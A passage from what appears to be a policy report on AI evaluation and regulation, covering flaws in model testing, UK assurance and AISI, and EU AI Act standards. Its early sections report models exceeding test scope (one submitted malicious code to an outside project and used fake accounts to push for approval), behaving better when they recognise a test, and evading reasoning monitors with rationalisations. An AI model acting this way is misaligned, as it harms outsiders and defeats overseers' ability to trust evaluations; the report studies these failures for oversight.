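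The number of attempts a tester allows can change a result even more. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A tester who allows ten attempts will therefore report a much higher ability than one who allows a single attempt, and both will be right. A single attempt is closer to what an ordinary customer gets, while a determined attacker would try many times.

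In July 2026, UK AISI's test conditions allowed a model to affect people outside the test. The institute gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they could do if misused, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These actions caused no harm, but in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval.

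The exercise itself was partly at fault. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a configuration error in some challenges, whose instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. A model that obeyed could not have solved the challenge as intended, so the test of hacking skill also measured willingness to break rules and gave higher marks for breaking them.

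AISI later replayed the worst case in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, a model works from a running summary of what has happened. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue while software simulated the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the rules.

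After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. With a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it attacked far less often, but still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

Mythos 5 would therefore have passed an ethics questionnaire at the point where its conduct failed. Six of the seven models in the replay showed a similar gap between answers and actions. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and not whether an attack would do harm, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* makes a related distinction between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Correct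 answers about harm show that a model can identify it, but a buyer also needs to know whether the model will act on that knowledge.

The replay covers only one kind of task. Its evidence about why models attacked comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, but the model can do this without anyone programming it to. Tests often have telltale features that a capable model can detect, such as an unlikely dilemma or a website that responds oddly.

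A simple calculation shows how far this could distort a result. Assume that a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

A model's test results can improve simply because it gets better at recognising tests. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, but never when it does, and it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer could then report a fourfold improvement even though behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

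Testers can't simply correct for a model recognising tests, because they don't know how often it does so. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The lower figure misses any suspicion the model did not write down. The higher figure may include suspicions that arose only when the researchers asked.

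A test can also overstate risk, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would avoid in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI left the model out of the published replay results for this reason, and warns that the 32% attack rate in the larger test is hard to interpret.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, with the rate falling from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models also showed much more awareness that their alignment might be being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the fall, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations could be true, and the published results cannot show how much each contributed, so it would be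 a mistake to treat the fall as a measured gain in safety.

### From the test to ordinary use

Even a fair test of a model may be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Bean also led a randomised trial, first released in 2025, in which about 1,300 people read short medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. The 2024 language models used in the trial named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered.

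A medical exam score would have missed all of this because the exam tests the model without a patient. Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer would have to run another trial with people to show that this closes the gap.

Developers have started to predict how AI will behave in use by simulating that use before release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), an essay on an online forum, gives figures from OpenAI's work on this method, which drew on about 1.3 million conversations. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the company predicted that an unwanted behaviour would appear in 1 in 10,000 messages, a typical error would mean a true rate of about 1 in 6,700 or 1 in 15,000. This is close enough for many decisions. But the method cannot estimate behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and such behaviour still matters on a popular service.

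### What flawed tests can still do

A common reply to these criticisms is that an inexact test can still be useful. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will still show which of two people is heavier. AISI and Anthropic used different methods, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, which makes that part of the ranking believable.

A flawed test can rank models reliably only if the flaw affects them all about equally. Models differ greatly in how often they recognise a test, so a comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors is less reliable than it looks. A ranking can help a buyer choose between two products, but a regulator with a threshold needs accurate scores, and contamination, extra effort and test recognition all shift the scores.

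Crude tests are better at catching gross failures. A model that tries to attack outsiders in 60% of runs has a serious problem, whatever the exact rate would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation, since some models have written the same thing in real use. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it may mean that the model is safe, that it lacked the ability to do harm or that it recognised the test. For now, standards can therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a clean result.

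Several remedies fix particular faults. Better sampling makes the questions more representative of the task, and Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. But people can still disagree about what "harmless" means, and a model may recognise a representative question as easily as any other.

Private test sets address the problem of leaked questions, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions are any good, so buyers have to trust whoever holds the test. Developers can still tune their systems to a hidden test if they can submit models repeatedly and see the scores. Using software to generate new tasks each time reduces leakage without secrecy, but the tests then cover only the kinds of task the software can produce.

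Monitoring after release looks at real use, so it avoids the artificial setting of a test. But it finds problems only after they have occurred, and it can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 test-run records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents and missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. A later scan of about 481 million records found the same four and no others as serious. The commentary on Anthropic's August report also mentions that one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months.

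Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss bad behaviour when the reasoning makes it look acceptable. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the maintainer was a simulated character, and every clearly invalid argument that AISI found pointed to that conclusion. AISI thinks a monitor that Anthropic uses would probably have missed the model's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

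Another approach is a structured safety argument, in which a developer states a conclusion, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, rather than relying on a single test. Critics can then see which claim is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 2026, does this for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Two of its claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

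Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says the publication process did not change its conclusions.

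A structured argument is only as reliable as its evidence, however carefully a developer sets it out. If a developer claims that a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that claim becomes weaker with each more capable model. A standard that accepted the claim would need to specify the level of capability at which it no longer holds, and would need a test of that capability on which models don't already score near the maximum.

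## What has the UK built, and what is missing?

The UK has a national laboratory working on AI measurement, a government institute that tests the most advanced models, and a private industry that sells checks on AI systems. The UK has not decided how much risk from an advanced model is too much, and nobody in government can require a developer to hand over a model for testing before release. Since 2022, ministers have mostly tried to make good testing easier to buy, and have left developers and their customers to decide whether to pay for it.

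### A market instead of a general law

The EU has a single AI law covering much of the economy, but the UK government chose in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and the laws they already enforce. For example, the medicines regulator covers software that reads X-rays because such software counts as a medical device, and equality law applies to employers who screen CVs with AI. Regulators can therefore act against many harmful systems, but developers have no general duty to test their systems against a standard.

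The government supported standards and testing in other ways. The AI Standards Hub opened in 2022 to help British organisations find AI standards and take part in writing them. Its founding partners were NPL, BSI and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an introduction to AI assurance for organisations that had never bought any. It explained techniques such as risk assessment, bias audits and conformity assessment. DSIT then published a study of the assurance market in November 2024 and a plan to expand that market, the Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap, in September 2025.

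Ministers also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced them by the start of 2026. In a House of Lords debate that January, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker complained that the policy had stalled, and that companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would contain. If that is right, the promised rules were already creating uncertainty for companies without providing any protection.

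Relying on existing laws also leaves gaps for people harmed by AI systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, describes the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and points out that no single body coordinates the regulators. The committee thinks large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. For example, a hospital could be liable for a fault in its X-ray software that only the supplier could have found.

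### The assurance industry and its problems

In its roadmap, the UK Government estimates that the British AI assurance market has more than 524 companies. They employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or about 24 employees and £1.9 million per company. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. The count depends heavily on which companies qualify, since the government also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms".

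In its roadmap, the government thinks the AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the wider use of AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) misdates the forecast to 2030, which would take growth of more than 60% a year.

These figures measure the industry's output but not how often its audits find real faults. The government admits the quality of the services is unclear. It cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. People who assess AI could already obtain certificates in the subject, but no issuer was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, so customers could not easily judge their value.

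Quality is the first of four obstacles the roadmap lists. The second is a shortage of skills, because a good assessor needs to know about machine learning, law and the sector where the system will be used. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

Access to information is another obstacle. Someone auditing the X-ray software may need its training data, its algorithm and a record of every change since release. The supplier may withhold these to protect trade secrets, or may never have kept the records. It may also create a security risk by handing over more than the auditor needs. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, have tried out one remedy, a secure computing environment for evaluating a model. Finally, the government thinks investors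 have little incentive to pay for new test methods, and developers and assurance firms have few places to do research together.

### Certifying people before products

The government compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance.

| Option | What an assessor checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | Customers can identify qualified people | Depends on courses and qualifications that are still incomplete |
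| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Audits by different firms become more consistent | Slow and costly, and may fix a method too early |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Gives firms a mark of credibility based on international standards | Few suitable standards exist yet |

The UK government chose to start with people rather than process certification. It was wary of process certification because of experience in cybersecurity, where certifying a product under an international scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. The government also worried that a certificate would lead people to think experts agree on how to audit AI when they don't, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as knowledge improves.

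Accreditation is limited because few standards yet cover the services that assurance firms provide. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, but that covers only a small part of what assurance firms do. Accreditation can also keep out newcomers. RTAU, a government unit, argued in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) for requirements strict enough to ensure competence but not so strict that they exclude start-ups with better techniques.

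*Going pro?* (2025), a study of AI assurance by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, lists codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices among the things a profession usually has besides an exam. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out the skills that different security specialists need. The government suggests certifying AI auditors first because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Auditors may not need an entirely new standard. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, they can apply an existing international standard for assurance work, ISAE 3000, although people disagree about how much extra guidance AI needs.

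Certifying people first is reasonable while the technical standards are immature, but it does little to settle what buyers care about most, which is whether a product is good enough. Two certified auditors could examine the same CV-screening tool, choose different fairness metrics and reach opposite conclusions, even if both acted professionally. The government placed certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, and none of the roadmap's three options would set a threshold that products must meet.

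The work has also moved slowly. The roadmap announced a consortium to prepare the new profession, and the government launched it about nine months later, in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) names BCS, the professional body for IT, as the government's partner. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* says the first year's work includes a code of ethics and a skills framework. The consortium also has to map what information auditors need from their customers. A certification or registration scheme would come only after that, so British buyers probably won't be able to hire an auditor registered under it before the second half of 2027. BCS had already called for registration of AI assurance professionals, so it has a stake in the result as well as expertise.

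### The Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap also created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, aimed at the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. An earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

NPL calls its new Centre for AI Measurement a cornerstone of the fund. The contract for the centre is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT). DSIT awarded it without a competition because it saw no reasonable alternative to NPL on technical grounds. It is unclear from the notice how the contract relates to the £11 million. If the money comes from the fund, the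 centre accounts for nearly all of it, leaving little for anyone else who wants to develop better tests.

The contract gives the centre four tasks:

- Set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing AI.
- Research good practice, evaluation and performance measures, especially for highly capable systems.
- Help companies develop and check new assurance products and services.
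- Share knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

The second task is the most relevant to the problems with AI tests, because it could produce written protocols that different laboratories can follow. NPL already does related work for the police, testing facial recognition systems and reporting how their performance varies between demographic groups.

The centre officially launched on 10 November 2026, seven months into the contract. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives the day's programme, which includes the centre's mission and strategy and two short talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols. NPL presented an initial programme of work at the launch, and its announcement lists no finished test method, reference data set or standard. This is unsurprising for a new research centre, but buyers and regulators cannot yet use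 anything it has made.

The budget is about £2.6 million a year, which has to cover everything from medical software to the most advanced general-purpose models. The centre's methods will not be compulsory, even if they are excellent, and somebody else will have to set the thresholds.

### Who is in charge now

Within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, the department that wrote the roadmap and paid for the centre. Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*).

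The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over AISI, overall AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce and an adviser to the prime minister now drive strategy. The business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

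Responsibility for the assurance market appears to have gone to the business department. Assurance is not on the Cabinet Office's list of changes, but a business department official was due to give the government's keynote speech at the centre's launch. Her job covers AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI industry. The people trying to build an industry of testers therefore seem to work for a different department from the people who know most about testing advanced models.

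Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to connect the two. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. If it became the industry standard, new assurance firms would not need to build their own tools. AISI could also help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could recognise the firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take AISI beyond security research and might overstretch its technical staff.

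### Best practice first

AISI began in 2023 and has since tested many models from leading US developers, some before release. It also works with counterparts in an international network, which completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. Developers give AISI access voluntarily. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that AISI's director said companies share unreleased models because they want to know about any dangers in them. The director also warned against expecting mature standards for today's AI while developers were preparing much more disruptive technology.

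By autumn 2026, the government wanted to move faster. On 22 September, the prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October, AISI set out its part in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where "frontier" means the most advanced systems. AISI argues that AI's abilities have outgrown several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models. It also warns that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development, so a check just before release can come too late.

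AISI wants new technical practices and controls to address gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). The institute plans to develop them with companies and other technical bodies, including its US counterpart. Practices that work could later inform formal technical standards. AISI states that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

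This order makes good technical sense because methods of testing AI are changing so quickly that an early standard could lock in a mistake. For example, evaluators usually limit how much computing power an AI agent may use during a test. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit changed the measured ability of the models and how fast the most advanced ones seemed to be improving. A standard that had fixed a low limit a year earlier would have led laboratories to underestimate what the models could do. In July 2026, the institute also found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, and one of its own exercises went wrong when a model attacked a real software project.

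Only willing companies adopt best practice, which is the weakness of starting with it. A developer that takes safety seriously may follow AISI's advice and delay a release, while a competitor ignores the advice and gains customers. Formal standards could take several more years and would not bind companies by themselves.

### Ten gaps

The day after AISI published its statement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry. The committee agreed its first report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November.

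The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but notes that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework.

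The UK has no definition of acceptable harm, no risk thresholds, no legal power to obtain access to models, and no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers do not have to report serious incidents or prove that their models are safe before release.

The lack of thresholds limits what AISI's findings can achieve. For example, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in AISI's simulated exercises, but no British rule sets what rate of such attempts is too high. In workplace safety, employers and inspectors can refer to published limits when they disagree. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which AI risks society should accept.

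Independent verification would change who controls the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and a less open company could decline to have one. With a legal power of access, a public body could choose which models to examine and publish its findings without the developer's permission.

The committee also finds too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It wants better ways for injured people to get compensation and more protection for whistleblowers.

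The remaining gap is weak safeguards for model releases that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. AISI can test such a model without permission, but only after publication. In 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strict rules that apply only to closed models might therefore delay a dangerous ability by less than a year.

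The committee thinks that no single law would be enough and that five approaches may be necessary:

- Specific laws and regulations for known risks.
- A legal duty on developers to prevent harm.
- Digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches.
- Criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm.
- International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety that the UK could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

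The duty to prevent harm could give voluntary standards legal weight without making them compulsory. A court would have to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable steps, and published best practice would be an obvious benchmark. Developers would be free to use a better method, but would have to defend it if something went wrong. A small company might find this harder than following a fixed list of requirements, because it would have to pay lawyers to predict what a court would consider reasonable.

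The committee presents its proposals as good for growth. Citing OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but it argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The government made much the same argument for voluntary assurance in the roadmap. Trust probably matters to a hospital choosing software, but the estimates of what AI might be worth if it spreads don't measure how much a law or an audit would increase its use.

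Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, which puts the response to this report in mid-January 2027.

### Whether access should stay voluntary

The main argument for keeping testing voluntary, apart from the tests being immature, is that the UK has limited power over the companies. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then release it later in Britain than elsewhere. Companies may also be more open with a research institute than with a regulator that can punish them for what it finds.

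In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked US developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The episode weakened the case for relying on goodwill, because even a developer willing to cooperate could have stopped when its own government asked it to.

A British law would have given the companies a legal reason to resist the request and given Britain something to negotiate with. It would not have fully solved the problem, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and might well have obeyed the American one. A law would also cover developers that never volunteered, which may include those with the most to hide.

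Parliament could address the ten gaps separately. It could require developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and give AISI access to models without first settling how to measure safety, and the information would help AISI and NPL develop better tests. These requirements would add few costs for a developer already working with AISI, but could add substantial costs for one that was not. Requiring proof of safety before release is much harder to justify now, because tests can't yet provide that proof for the most advanced models. Without an agreed threshold, a regulator with the power to stop a release would have to rely on its own judgement in each case, and developers would not know in advance what they had to achieve.

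## How does the EU turn the AI Act into technical standards?

Unlike the UK, the EU chose to pass a general AI law. The AI Act puts binding duties on the companies behind high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen CVs or read X-rays, but states most of those duties in broad terms. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. By early December 2026, the Commission had accepted only one standard for this purpose. It covers how a company manages quality but sets no minimum level of accuracy, fairness or security for AI systems.

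Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products such as toys and lifts and left the details to standards. A company can ignore the standards and prove in some other way that its product meets the law, but if it follows them, it gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to follow the standards.

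### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

Quality management was the first of the Act's requirements to have an accepted standard. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to keep a documented quality management system covering 13 things, including testing procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. A company that makes CV-screening software must therefore have testing procedures, but the list doesn't specify what they should contain.

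The standard that fills in the detail is EN 18286:2026. It went through six steps:

1. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee, drafted the text. National standards bodies appoint these experts.
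3. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to public enquiry in October 2025. At this stage anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Their rules normally require a formal vote of the national bodies after the enquiry, but in 2025 they agreed to let late AI standards skip it if the enquiry went well.
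5. The Commission assessed the standard against the Act and against its own request.
6. On 14 October 2026, the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Until a citation appears, following a standard has no special legal effect.

The Commission has more influence over the drafting than this sequence suggests. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not write the text or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission later agreed to assess each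 requested standard before its public enquiry as well.

The officials use a checklist that the Commission and the standards bodies agreed on. A standard should be clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and provide objectively verifiable evidence that a product meets the law. A standard that met both criteria would give buyers a measurable way to tell whether a product complies.

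A national government or the European Parliament can formally object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What EN 18286 requires

The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defined quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. Its clauses covered identifying the rules that apply, assigning responsibility, training staff, testing and validating the system, managing data, controlling suppliers and changes, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex matched the clauses to the Act's articles, as every harmonised standard for the Act must.

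For the CV company, this means writing down who can approve a release, how staff test the software, and what happens when a customer reports that it rejects too many women. An auditor could check whether the company has these procedures and follows them, but could not use EN 18286 to decide how many women the software may wrongly reject, because the standard sets no performance level.

A company that already has a quality system under another law does not have to build a second one. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, so the X-ray company could add the AI requirements to its existing procedures. The standard also reaches beyond the EU, because members of CEN and CENELEC, including the UK's standards body, have to adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. The AI Act itself does not apply in Britain.

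CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17. Complying with that article doesn't show that the CV software is accurate or fair, so the announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" is an overstatement. Accuracy and fairness fall under Articles 10 and 15, which need their own standards.

There is also some doubt about how the legal presumption applies to Article 17, which sets duties for the company. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system. The Commission still treats Article 17 as something a standard can cover, but it rejected the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this role because that standard has a different concept of risk. In practice, a regulator would find it hard to fault a company's quality system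 if it followed a standard the Commission had cited for that purpose.

The Commission's checklist also fits EN 18286 poorly. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The enquiry draft had separate clauses on competence and resources. A quality-management standard has to cover these, but this makes the first standard to support the AI Act unusual for European product law and a poor guide to whether the others will meet the checklist.

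### If a standard is late or inadequate

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Providers that follow the common specifications get the same presumption of conformity, and those that do not must justify that their alternative is at least equivalent.

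The fallback gives the Commission leverage, but using it would be difficult. Officials would have to settle the same technical questions that have delayed JTC 21, probably with less help from the people who build the systems. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could help the CV company understand the law, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

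The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed wider changes, aiming to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. The October 2026 proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let companies rely on interim results from the drafting process. The last change would be useful in AI, where a good test method may be ready long before the rest of a standard.

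### The drafts that matter most to a buyer

The remaining standards deal with the properties that a hospital or employer most wants to know about. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in October 2026 | None |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | None; the provider sets the criteria |
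| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | None in its scope or principles |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public comment from October 2026 | The provider picks the metric and tolerances |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 | Not yet known |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft on the July 2026 list | Not yet known | Not yet known |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the most explicit about thresholds. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but its scope clause states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider has to identify how its system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risks. It then compares the remaining risk with its own criteria. An annex discusses the evidence a provider can use to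 support those criteria.

This approach comes from medical devices, where the international risk-management standard, ISO 14971, also leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer. It makes sense because the same European draft has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and X-ray software, and no single figure could suit all three. But an outside body reviews many medical devices before sale, while developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act. For those uses, a company can therefore write the criteria, run the tests and decide that it has passed.

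*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the bias draft. A provider has to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes age and disability, which the US hiring guidelines leave out. For each risk, the provider chooses a fairness metric, justifies the choice and fixes its error tolerances before testing. It records this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft states that a system cannot do well on every fairness metric at once.

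Two of these rules improve on common practice. Fixing the tolerances in advance makes it harder to change them after seeing the results. The draft also counts doubt against the supplier, as in guarded acceptance, so a system must be shown to be acceptable and does not pass merely because a test found no problem.

The provider's freedom to choose the limit can cancel out that strictness. The CV tool has an impact ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.03. If the company had set 0.80 as its lowest acceptable ratio, the tool would fail, because the data do not show that its true ratio is above that level. It would pass with a limit of 0.60. The company would have to justify the lower figure in its documentation, but nothing would change unless authorities read the justification and disagreed with it.

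Napolitano also criticises the secrecy of the bias profile, which only the provider and the authorities would see. Job applicants would have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. The draft also requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. Some of the worst problems appear in those outcomes. Global Witness, a campaign group, found that Facebook in France showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisements targeted neither sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found Facebook's advertising system discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its system looks for the people most interested in each advertisement.

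CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), gives more detail about methods. It covers attacks that corrupt training data or a ready-made model, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attempts to extract confidential information, and flaws in the model itself. For each kind, it has requirements to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. It also has clauses on adversarial testing and red teaming, including one on what the tester should assume an attacker knows.

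Its stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. Its principles let a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies them in the documentation. They also allow for some remaining risk, since nobody can remove all of it. This flexibility is sensible because attacks change quickly, but it makes the result depend more on the assessor's judgement.

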